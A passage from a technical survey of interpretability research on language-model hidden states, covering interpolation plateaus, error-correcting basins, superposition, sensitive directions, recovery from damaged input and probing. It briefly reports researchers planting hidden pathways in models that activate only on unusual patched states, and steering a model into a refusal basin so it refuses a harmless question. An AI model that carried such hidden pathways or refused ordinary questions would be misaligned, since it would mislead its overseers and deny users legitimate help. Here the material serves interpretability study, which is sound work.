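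The random pairs also have a less natural endpoint, because at α = 1 the model has the last state from one passage and the context from another, a combination neither passage would produce. The sharpening with model size and training may therefore partly reflect how models handle mismatched contexts.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated the states instead of moving them in a straight line, and measured the output one layer before the end because the last layer behaves atypically. Either choice, or a difference between versions of Gemma, might explain the disagreement.

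### What the relative distance conceals

Janiak and colleagues' curves show the relative distance d(α)/d(1), which makes pairs with very different outputs easy to compare. But every curve then ends at 1, even if the two prompts produce almost the same output. Consider two invented pairs:

| | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, distance | 10 | 100 | 190 | 200 |
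| Pair 1, relative distance | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Pair 2, distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Pair 2, relative distance | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

On the relative scale, pair 1 has a flat stretch up to at least α = 0.25 and pair 2 has none. Yet the output of pair 1 has moved 10 units by then, more than twice as far as the output of pair 2 moves in total. Janiak and colleagues interpret near-straight curves as a sign that both states lie in the same stable region. That interpretation requires d(1) to be small, and the relative curve doesn't show how large d(1) is.

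Measuring distance only from A's output also makes the second flat stretch ambiguous. A constant distance from one point doesn't mean that the output has stopped moving, because it could be travelling around that point in a circle. One remedy is to measure the distance to both ends and compute

distance to A's output / (distance to A's output + distance to B's output)

This ratio also can't distinguish an output that lies between the two original outputs from one that is far from both. If the two outputs are 10 units apart, the point halfway between them scores 0.5, but so does an unrelated output 100 units from both. It is therefore safest to report both distances instead of the ratio.

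Averaging across pairs can also be misleading. If every pair's curve has a sharp jump but the jumps occur at different values of α, the median curve looks smooth. Janiak and colleagues avoid this by also finding the steepest slope of each curve and then taking the median of those slopes.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance between final hidden states as its output measure because plots of KL divergence tend to obscure the flat stretches. A claim that a change in the hidden state doesn't affect the predictions still needs KL divergence or another measure of the predictions.

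### How the layers build a boundary

In GPT-2 Large, each layer after the patch makes the flat stretches flatter and the jump between them sharper. The number of layers between the patch and the measurement matters most, although early layers have a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. Janiak and colleagues' results fit this pattern in Qwen2-1.5B, where patching after the seventh layer instead of the first gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

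A toy calculation shows how many weak effects can add up. Suppose a state's position between A and B is a number x from 0 to 1, and each layer changes it to

g(x) = 3x² − 2x³

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other point slightly towards the nearer end. A state that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.002 after six. One that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.998 after six. Each layer multiplies the slope at the midpoint by 1.5, so six layers together produce a slope of about 11 and a sharp boundary, although no single layer has one.

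One can find which component produces the flat stretches by freezing parts of the network. Freezing the MLPs means replacing their output at every layer after the patch with its average over all values of α, so that only the attention outputs can still vary with α. In GPT-2 Large, this eliminates the flat stretches, whereas freezing the attention outputs in the same way barely affects them.

Some straightening of the curve is expected when the MLPs are frozen, since they contain much of the network's nonlinearity. But attention could also have produced flat stretches, because once one attention score is far above the others, softmax gives that token nearly all the weight and further small changes have little effect. The experiment suggests that this isn't the main cause in GPT-2 Large. Rescaling the vectors isn't essential either, because a version of the model without layer normalisation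 gives almost the same curves.

### Natural states and imitations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found flat stretches around only some points in the space. They rotated hidden states of GPT-2 Small in random directions. When the starting state came from real text, the KL divergence barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. There was no such plateau when they started from random vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

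Giglemiani and colleagues tried to build more convincing imitations of real states from the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Their best version matched how often the directions are normally active and the angles between them. Moving these imitations towards random points still changed the output sooner than moving real states did. The flat stretches therefore seem to depend on some structure of real states that the imitations lack.

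The most detailed comparison is by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They extended the arc described above into a full circle through a hidden state, centred on the origin, and sent all its points through a block of several layers. Let η(θ) be the block's output for the point at angle θ. The speed of the output is

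‖dη/dθ‖

The block brings neighbouring points closer together, relative to other parts of the circle, where the speed is low, and spreads them apart where the speed is high. Finlayson and colleagues call a zone of low speed a basin.

On a circle through two natural states, the speed was low near each state and peaked between them, like a barrier between two basins. Finlayson and colleagues compared this with two kinds of synthetic state. Gaussian states come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Shuffled states take each coordinate from a different natural state, which preserves each coordinate's spread but not the relations between coordinates. Two synthetic states usually lay in the same basin.

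They then used barrier height to tell natural pairs from synthetic ones. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Natural against Gaussian | Natural against shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

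The speed profiles of natural and synthetic states did not differ much over a single layer. The contrast appeared only over several layers, as one would expect if each layer contributes a little. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to the MLPs, based on their own observations and earlier work.

Natural and synthetic states also differ in a way that can be measured without pairs. Natural states usually grow longer as they pass through the layers, while synthetic ones often shrink. At the best layer for each model, this difference alone separated natural from Gaussian states with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, but near the end of Llama and Qwen it fell to about chance. After more layers, synthetic states began to grow at nearly the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the network moves an unusual state towards the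 region where natural states lie.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) provides more direct evidence of such correction. After a vector was added to the residual stream, the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states shrank over later layers, and the difference between them along the added direction decayed exponentially. However, the angle would also shrink if later layers added so much to both states that the disturbance became a small part of the whole, and the difference along the added direction would also fall if the layers rotated it into other directions. Measuring the total length of the difference at each layer would help to distinguish true correction from these alternatives.

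### Regions for different languages

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for regions that correspond to a feature of the text. They averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles, then subtracted the English average from the other two to get an English-to-Chinese and an English-to-Greek direction. Starting from states in two articles per language, they mapped how much the next few layers stretch the space in these two directions. Each map had three basins, one per language, and each starting state lay in the basin of its own language.

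The English basin was the largest. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that English has a privileged place in the model because most of the training text was English. The choice of directions may also play a part. Both start from English, so moving backwards along either leads away from Chinese and Greek, into a region that no other language occupies. Repeating the maps with directions that start from Chinese would test this.

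The basin a state was in predicted the model's output. When Finlayson and colleagues moved a state from the English basin to the Chinese one, the most likely next token changed from English to Chinese. Their adaptive method uses this to choose how far to move each state, stopping at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The usual method adds the same vector every time. The table compares the two on 10,000 tokens of English web text from outside Wikipedia. The last row shows the result of trying every distance for each token and choosing the best.

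| How far to move the state | Chinese next token | Next token in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Same distance every time, tuned in advance | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Lowest speed in the neighbouring basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best distance for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method's advantage is modest, only about one percentage point on Wikipedia text. But it found good distances without tuning in nearly all cases, which suggests that the basins are related to how the model chooses a language.

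Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved only the first state of its response into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the states at later tokens also fell into that basin without further intervention.

### From a flat stretch to an ignored difference

If d(α) stays near zero up to α = 0.4, replacing A with any point in the first 40 percent of the path has almost no effect on the final state that the later layers compute. In terms of the behavioural null-space, F(A + v) ≈ F(A) for this particular A and every vector v = α(B − A) with 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.4.

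It is easy to infer too much from this. Suppose A comes from an email with a deadline today and B from the same email with a deadline next month, and the verdict changes from "urgent" to "not urgent" at α = 0.5. The model ignores two fifths of the difference between the states, but it does not ignore the deadline. What matters for the relevance of the whole difference is the distance at α = 1:

| Distance from A's output along the path | What it suggests about the difference between A and B |
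|---|---|
| Near zero all the way to α = 1 | The output ignores the whole difference |
| Near zero, then a jump | The output ignores a small part of the difference but not all of it |
| A steady rise to a high value | The output responds to the difference gradually |

The first row needs only a measurement at α = 1, which is ordinary patching. Interpolation also shows how the output responds between the two states, including any change that reverses before the interpolation reaches B, which comparing only the two ends would miss.

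A flat stretch around one state may not be as wide around another. Suppose a boundary lies 0.4 units from A and 0.1 units from another state C, in the same direction. A 0.2-unit change in that direction has no effect on A but pushes C over the boundary. Supporting a claim that the model ignores a certain kind of change therefore requires testing paths from many starting states, including some near boundaries. The width of the flat stretch also depends on the direction of the path.

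### The objection that interpolated states are off-distribution

There may be no prompt that produces the points between A and B. A simple geometric argument suggests that most paths leave the natural states, meaning those that prompts produce, almost at once. Many researchers think that a hidden state is a sum of a few directions, each representing one feature, and that the space holds far more of these directions than it has dimensions. They call this superposition. In a small example, the space has three dimensions and eight feature directions, only two of which can be active at a time. Natural states then lie on 28 planes, one for each pair of directions. A straight path from one plane to another leaves the first plane immediately. It may cross other planes at single points, but it contains no other natural states until it reaches B.

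In a larger model, A and B might each combine 100 directions. If they have none in common, every point between them combines 200. At α = 0.1, the state contains all of A's directions at 90 percent strength and all of B's at 10 percent. Natural states may vary in how many directions they combine, say from 80 to 120, but 200 would be unusual. A path that adds only one direction is an exception if the state could also have had that direction in a natural run.

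If this picture is right, a flat stretch near A shows that the model tolerates many faint, unrelated directions at once. Heimersheim and Mendel had expected this. According to one theory, networks that compute with superposed features must suppress faint directions, or the interference between them would grow too large. But they admit that their result might just mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". A commenter on their post argued that a model that predicts well and represents features as directions would produce similar results even without superposition.

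The strongest evidence for the objection comes from paths between states with a known order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average hidden states for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. Moving the hidden state in a straight line across the loop made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, while moving it along a curve through the average states shifted probability from each day to the next.

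Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how unnatural the outputs were along each path. At each point, they took the distance from the output probabilities p to the nearest probabilities q on a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs,

−log Σ √(pᵢ · qᵢ)

and averaged it over the path. For days of the week, the result was 0.93 on the straight line and 0.34 on the curve. For questions about people's ages, it was 13.49 and 5.21. Some advantage for the curve is to be expected, because it passes through the average states of the very answers that define ordinary outputs. But the experiment does show that a jump on a straight line needn't mean that the model has only two categories. Here, the ordered states in between exist, and the line misses them.

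Training can even make in-between points meaningless. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which any of 50 "M" words is always followed by an "N" word, and any of 50 "P" words by a "Q" word. They fed the models points on the line between the average embedding of the M words and that of the P words. Early in training, the prediction changed smoothly from N to Q along this line. After 500,000 steps, the largest model had memorised much of its data and gave N words a low probability even at the average of the M words, though it still usually predicted N words after real M words. The study used input embeddings and tiny, heavily overtrained models, so its result may not carry over to large language models.

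Interpolation can still support a correct conclusion when it passes through unnatural states. Grant and colleagues describe a part of the hidden state that affects the output only through its sign. Suppose singular nouns always put a number between −5 and −3 in that part, and plural nouns one between 3 and 5. Along a path from −4 to 4, the output stays constant except for a jump at zero. The values between −3 and 3 are all off-distribution, but the flat stretches on either side of the jump correctly show that only the sign matters. The exact position of the jump does not matter for ordinary text, because no ordinary noun produces a value near it.

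Discarding the points farthest from natural states may not help. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) hid extra pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when an unusual state was patched in. Liu and Chen then used two common measures of distance from natural states to try to identify which patches produced the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway. The AUROC never exceeded 0.62. On a task about "he" and "she", it was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural states than the sound ones.

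Liu and Chen used a better test, repeating each run while forcing every MLP neuron after the patch to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the preference for that answer weakened, the patch's effect had depended on unusual activity. The test worked well when hidden pathways pushed single neurons out of range, but was less reliable when only the combination of neuron activations was unusual.

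In GPT-2 and Pythia models without added pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent on one grammar task, but only for a method designed to avoid the directions most likely to carry the relevant feature. These figures are for patches, but the same test would work for interpolation paths if each path were repeated with the later neurons kept in range, to see whether the flat stretches and the jump stay where they were.

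Finlayson and colleagues' results support both sides. Natural states differ measurably from synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance, so an interpolated state can match natural states on simple statistics without being natural. But the basins they found by moving through artificial points predicted which language the model would write. Flat stretches therefore probably reflect trained networks' tendency to suppress small disturbances to the states they normally produce, which is a weaker property than ignoring a feature of the input.

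## Comparing directions of change

Interpolation follows one path between two hidden states. A related experiment moves a single hidden state the same distance in many directions and compares the effects on the output. If a move in one direction changes the output and an equal move in another doesn't, the later layers pass on the first change and suppress or don't use the second. Some researchers hope to find a model's features this way without guessing them in advance.

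Even a purely linear network would respond more to some directions than to others. A small push v changes the output by about J·v, where J is the matrix of the output's gradients, so any part of v that J maps to zero has no effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that a random push has 86 to 94 percent of its squared length in directions that J maps to zero. At 90 percent, the push has the same effect as one about a third as long that lies entirely in directions the output responds to. The theory of superposition makes a more specific prediction than unequal responses.

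### Superposition and error correction

Superposition means having more feature directions than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that r features can all have perpendicular directions in m dimensions only if r is at most m.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks arrange their features in regular shapes such as pentagons. If five features lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and only one is active, at strength 1, then projecting the state onto each direction gives 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The readings for the four inactive features are interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. But if the two features on either side of an inactive one are active together, the inactive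 feature reads 0.62, and still reads 0.31 after the correction. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

In larger spaces, any two feature directions typically overlap less, but there are more overlaps. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.036. If 50 features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about 0.25.

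Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that also compute with such features, for example by working out which pairs are active together. Interference in one layer enters the next layer's calculations and can grow exponentially with depth, so they place an error-correction layer after each computing layer. This layer reduces interference of up to ε to at most ε/c, where c is a large number. They prove that a network with d neurons per layer can then emulate a logic circuit about d^1.5 wide and many layers deep. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could emulate a circuit a million wide. Those factors can be large at realistic sizes, though, and the proof assumes that every feature is either on or off.

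Error correction has to suppress faint features and preserve strong ones. Suppose it removes every feature below a strength of 0.5. A push along one feature's direction gets through once its length reaches 0.5. A push spread evenly over two perpendicular features needs a length of 0.71, and one spread over 100 needs a length of 5. The theory thus predicts flat stretches around natural states that are shortest in the directions of single features.

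*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports some direct evidence that layers in five of seven major families of open models counteract part of what the preceding layer added. However, it proposes that this happens because one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, which could occur without superposition.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel tested the prediction about directions in GPT-2 Small. They had no list of the model's features, so they pushed one real hidden state towards another. The difference between two real states should consist of a few hundred features and so be more concentrated than a random push. They also pushed the same states towards random vectors with a matching covariance. The output jumped sooner when the push was towards a real state, as predicted.

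Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from A towards B means adding B − A, which also removes part of A, and removing what a state contains may do more than adding something new. They therefore pushed A along C − B, the difference between two other states. On average over about two million tokens, these pushes changed the output less than those that subtract A, and whether B and C were real or random made little difference. The original comparison subtracted A for both real and random B, but after rescaling to equal length, the two kinds of push may have removed different amounts of A. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post saying he is less confident in the result.

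The one remaining difference was that random pushes with the covariance of real states changed the output more than pushes drawn evenly from all directions. A linear network could show the same difference if its real states vary mostly in directions that affect later layers.

Giglemiani and colleagues built imitations of real states from the directions of a sparse autoencoder and tested them in the original set-up. They pushed real states towards 1,000 targets of each kind and recorded where the output changed fastest. The table gives the average position of this point, as a distance and as a share of the path to the target. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution for each kind of target and the one for real states, so 0 means they match exactly.

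| Target | Distance | KS | Share of path | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real state | 20.6 | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| Random vector, matching covariance | 26.2 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.62 |
| Autoencoder directions chosen at random | 25.7 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Directions matched for how often they are active | 24.9 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.27 |
| Directions also matched for the angles between them | 21.7 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.22 |

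The most careful imitations came closest to real states when measured by distance. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real state is more than an arbitrary collection of autoencoder directions. But the careful imitations also lay nearer to the starting states than the simpler matched ones did, and directions chosen at random matched real states slightly better when measured by share of the path. All these pushes also subtract the starting state, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies too. The evidence that the autoencoder captures something useful is stronger, because all three kinds of imitation were closer to real states than random vectors on both measures.

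Lee and Heimersheim also pushed states along single autoencoder directions. These pushes always had more effect than pushes in uniformly random directions, but only some had more effect than the covariance-matched pushes. Directions from autoencoders that use fewer features at a time had the largest effects.

### Pure directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare candidate feature directions with mixtures of the same directions instead of random ones. If later layers treat "gender" and "wealth" as separate features, a push that is half one and half the other should have less effect than an equal push along either alone. The test has five steps:

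1. Write at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Subtract the hidden states within each pair and average the differences. The result is called a contrastive direction.
2. Take a hidden state from unrelated web text, and adjust two contrastive directions so that they are perpendicular to it and to each other.
3. Rotate the state towards the first direction without changing its length, and measure how far the hidden state at the second-to-last layer moves.
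4. Find the smallest angle at which the median movement over 30 starting states passes a threshold. The threshold is half the largest median movement that the weaker of the two directions can produce.
5. Do the same for the second direction and for mixtures of the two.

The angle in step 4, which the researchers call the plateau-breaking angle, marks the end of the flat stretch. They built 33 contrastive directions for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. They kept only the 318 pairs of directions that were already almost perpendicular, because the adjustment in step 2 would distort the others.

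A mixture has the direction cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two adjusted directions. At φ = 0 it is purely d₁, and at φ = 45° it is an even mixture. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles at which the pure directions end the flat stretch, and α the angle for the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit a single number p to the equation

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

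For two equally sensitive directions and an even mixture, α₁ = α₂, and cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2. The equation becomes

2 · (sin α / (√2 · sin α₁))^p = 1

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

The table shows how much larger sin α must be for the mixture than for a pure direction. The values in the last column apply if each pure direction ends the flat stretch at 30 degrees.

| p | Factor for sin α | Angle for an even mixture |
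|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 1.05 | 31.5° |
| 2.4 | 1.06 | 32.0° |
| 3 | 1.12 | 34.1° |
| 3.4 | 1.15 | 35.2° |
| Unlimited | 1.41 | 45.0° |

With an unlimited p, each direction has its own threshold, as in the error-correction example above. With p = 2, the response depends only on the overall size of the push after each direction is rescaled by its sensitivity. This size comes from a weighted sum of squares, which has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so it can't favour thousands of overlapping features over their mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore treat p above 2 as a sign of error correction that spares features.

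The comparison covered three kinds of candidate direction and three controls in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. MELBO searches for directions that change later layers as much as possible, without using labelled prompts. Principal components are the directions along which ordinary states vary most. Random differences are the strictest control. Each is the average difference between 30 pairs of real states, as a contrastive direction is, except that the paired texts have no concept in common.

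| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

For contrastive directions, p was also about 2.3 in five other models from different families. Mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layer, the output measure, the threshold or the source of the starting states. When they gradually turned 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

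Nobody knows the true features of these models, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test on a toy network whose features they knew. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs in which two out of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features are on. They found that p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, and 2 for random directions. The contrastive directions, with a p of 2.3, could therefore be imperfect estimates of features with a much higher p. The researchers put little weight on the exact numbers because the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

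### Whether so small a departure can identify features

The difference between 2.3 and 2 is small but consistent. The intervals for contrastive and autoencoder directions are clearly above 2, while the MELBO interval is only just above it. Because the random differences use the same averaging, averaging alone can't explain the higher values. Still, a mixture needs only 5 or 6 percent more push, far less than the simplest theory, in which directions have independent thresholds, would predict.

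A linear network could also produce this result. If the effects of two equally sensitive directions on the output partly oppose each other, with a negative cosine c between them, an even mixture of the two needs a push longer by a factor of 1/√(1 + c). A cosine of −0.11 is enough for a factor of 1.06, the same as p = 2.4. For this to explain the averages, opposing effects would have to be more common among contrastive pairs than among the controls, and there is no obvious reason for that. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this explanation. In a linear network, c would change sign and the mixture would need a shorter push than either direction alone, whereas separate thresholds for the two features would still make it need a longer one. The published mixtures all combine positive amounts of both directions, so they do not include this test.

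Even if the average effect is real, p is a poor tool for finding individual features. In early experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

A later test also cast some doubt on the "necessary" part. Ferreira da Silva applied the method to Qwen3.6-27B, using directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token. For 100 pairs of Chinese words, the test did not find these directions privileged over their mixtures, although contrastive directions in the same model passed the test. Because J-lens otherwise seems to work well, the result lowered his confidence in both methods.

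*In search of natural features* (2026) uses a different measure of error correction, which has a similar problem. Its score compares how strongly an MLP amplifies a direction when the hidden state contains a lot of it and when it contains little. In GPT-2 Small, autoencoder features scored higher on average than the hidden states of ordinary text. But searches for the highest score, started from the hidden states of more than 100,000 tokens, all ended at one of four directions, associated with the word "the", blank spaces, the continuation of words and abstract nouns. GPT-2 surely uses more than four features, so searching for the strongest error correction doesn't find them all.

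Error correction might also work without acting on individual features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that natural states may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers may return stray states to it. Finlayson and colleagues favour a similar account, in which layers draw states into basins. Many experiments could give similar results whether the model has a basin or a direction for Chinese text.

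Other comparisons also find that pushes in meaningful directions have more effect than random pushes of the same size, but they don't show why. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) added the vector for a concept to the hidden states at one place in a text and tested whether the model could report where. When the test used random vectors of the same length, with 180,000 trials for each of three models, the models named the right place in only 0 to 6.7 percent of trials, far less often than with concept vectors. They also reported an injection no more often than in runs without one, so they were not just detecting that a state was unusual. Error correction could explain the weaker response to random vectors, but so could linear effects alone, because most of a random push has no effect on the output.

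### Recovery from damaged inputs

Changes to the text can be compared in the same way. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) rewrote multiple-choice exam questions and found that two rewrites can both move the hidden state far even when only one changes the answer. It then tried to repair wrong answers in a Qwen model by adding the difference between the original and the rewritten question at one attention component. This repaired 16 of 37 failures in one set of questions, while random directions of the same size repaired none in 148 attempts. Directions from other questions with the same correct letter succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts, so the repair depended on more than favoring the correct letter.

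*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies how models recover from damaged input on their own. Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced them with function words, scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer options and the answer in the passage intact. They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small transformers without MLPs on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers. The small transformers often still predicted the right next number.

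To see where recovery happens, they patched states from the undamaged run into the damaged one. In the first layer of the larger of the small transformers, which has ten layers, patching a damaged position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. This is largely expected, because an intact position can differ between the two runs only through attention. But by the fourth or fifth layer, patching damaged positions had almost no effect, and patching intact ones mattered more. Near the last layer, nearly all the effect came from patching the position that produces the prediction. The language models showed a similar shift.

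Since these small networks have no MLPs, they can't recover through the MLP-based suppression that flattens the response in GPT-2 Large. Attention can instead gather the missing information from other positions. Recovery from damaged text is therefore weak evidence for the error correction that superposition requires, even though both make the output more stable.

The hidden states did differ between recovery and failure. In the ten-layer network, the cosine similarity between the final position's damaged and undamaged states stayed at about 0.95 when the network recovered, but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. Garg and Beck also interpolated from the undamaged state to the damaged one and compared the change in the correct answer's logit with a linear prediction from the gradient. In the language models, the prediction error was about twice as large for failures as for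 recoveries a quarter of the way along, and about four times as large at the end. Failed inputs may have crossed a boundary between stable regions while the others stopped short of it, though a smooth curve could produce the same ratios.

The language models' states encode damage to the input, even though the damage often leaves the answer unchanged. A probe could distinguish damaged from undamaged inputs almost perfectly from the earliest layers, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Another probe on the first layer's state predicted which damaged inputs would lead to a wrong answer, with an average AUROC of 0.78.

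When a model recovers from damage to its input, the damaged detail may have been irrelevant or redundant. If a model answers correctly after someone scrambles the letters of a few words, the exact spelling of those words was irrelevant to that answer, at least for that amount of scrambling. If it continues 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 correctly after someone replaces the 6, that number may have been redundant, because the other numbers also reveal the step size, just as either feature is enough in the "or" function. Damaging more of the sequence tests for redundancy, and in Garg and Beck's experiments accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased.

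The language models may also have learned the answer in training. A model that names the right capital with half the passage missing may not be using the passage at all. Asking about invented facts would separate recovery from recall, because the model can learn those facts only from the passage.

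## Decoding a feature with a probe and testing whether the model uses it

In Garg and Beck's experiments, a probe could tell damaged text from undamaged text almost perfectly, although the damage often left the model's answer unchanged. A feature can therefore be easy to decode from a hidden state and still have little effect on the output. Interpreting a probe requires knowing how much it could have learned by itself and testing separately whether the model uses the feature.

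### Training and scoring a linear probe

To find out whether hidden states encode a word's part of speech, one runs the model on text with known parts of speech and saves the state h at each word. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes

probabilities = softmax(A·h + b)

where A is a matrix with one row for each possible value of the feature and b is a vector of constants. Training adjusts A and b so that the correct values get high probabilities. The probe's score is its accuracy on words outside the training data, compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

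A probe's test data must be independent of its training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, saved hidden states while Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step, and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained a probe to predict which states would lead to the right answer. Because states from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, Mehrafarin and Konstas put all of a question's states in either the training set or the test set. Only 17 percent of the states led to the right answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been 83 percent accurate. They therefore measured AUROC, which averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks.

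A probe's weights don't show where in the state the feature lies. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is the feature plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so it gives the second a large weight, although that number contains no information about the feature. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas built the directions for their interventions from the average states of the two classes rather than from the probe's weights.

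### Control tasks

A probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "The" might always be tag 7 and "dog" always tag 31. The model can't have organised its hidden states around these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

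selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows the results, in percent, for hidden states of ELMo, an early recurrent language model, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

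The large MLP scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labelling of the words. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy because it makes the word itself easier to identify.

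*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. A probe with a low control score is therefore bad at memorising words, but it may still be able to work out the part of speech from clues about the context.

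### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens is a probe that needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

logits = W · norm(h)

Here W is the model's output matrix and norm is its final rescaling step. This gives a ranking of next tokens after every layer. It works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens's top prediction in BLOOM and OPT-125M was often the input token, in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was so biased towards certain tokens that its average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the KL divergence between the final outputs of a Pythia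 model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion was 0.0068 bits.

The cause is that layers represent the same information in different ways, and the output layer fits only the last. The tuned lens first translates the state:

logits = W · norm(A·h + b)

Belrose and colleagues train a separate A and b for each layer to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has.

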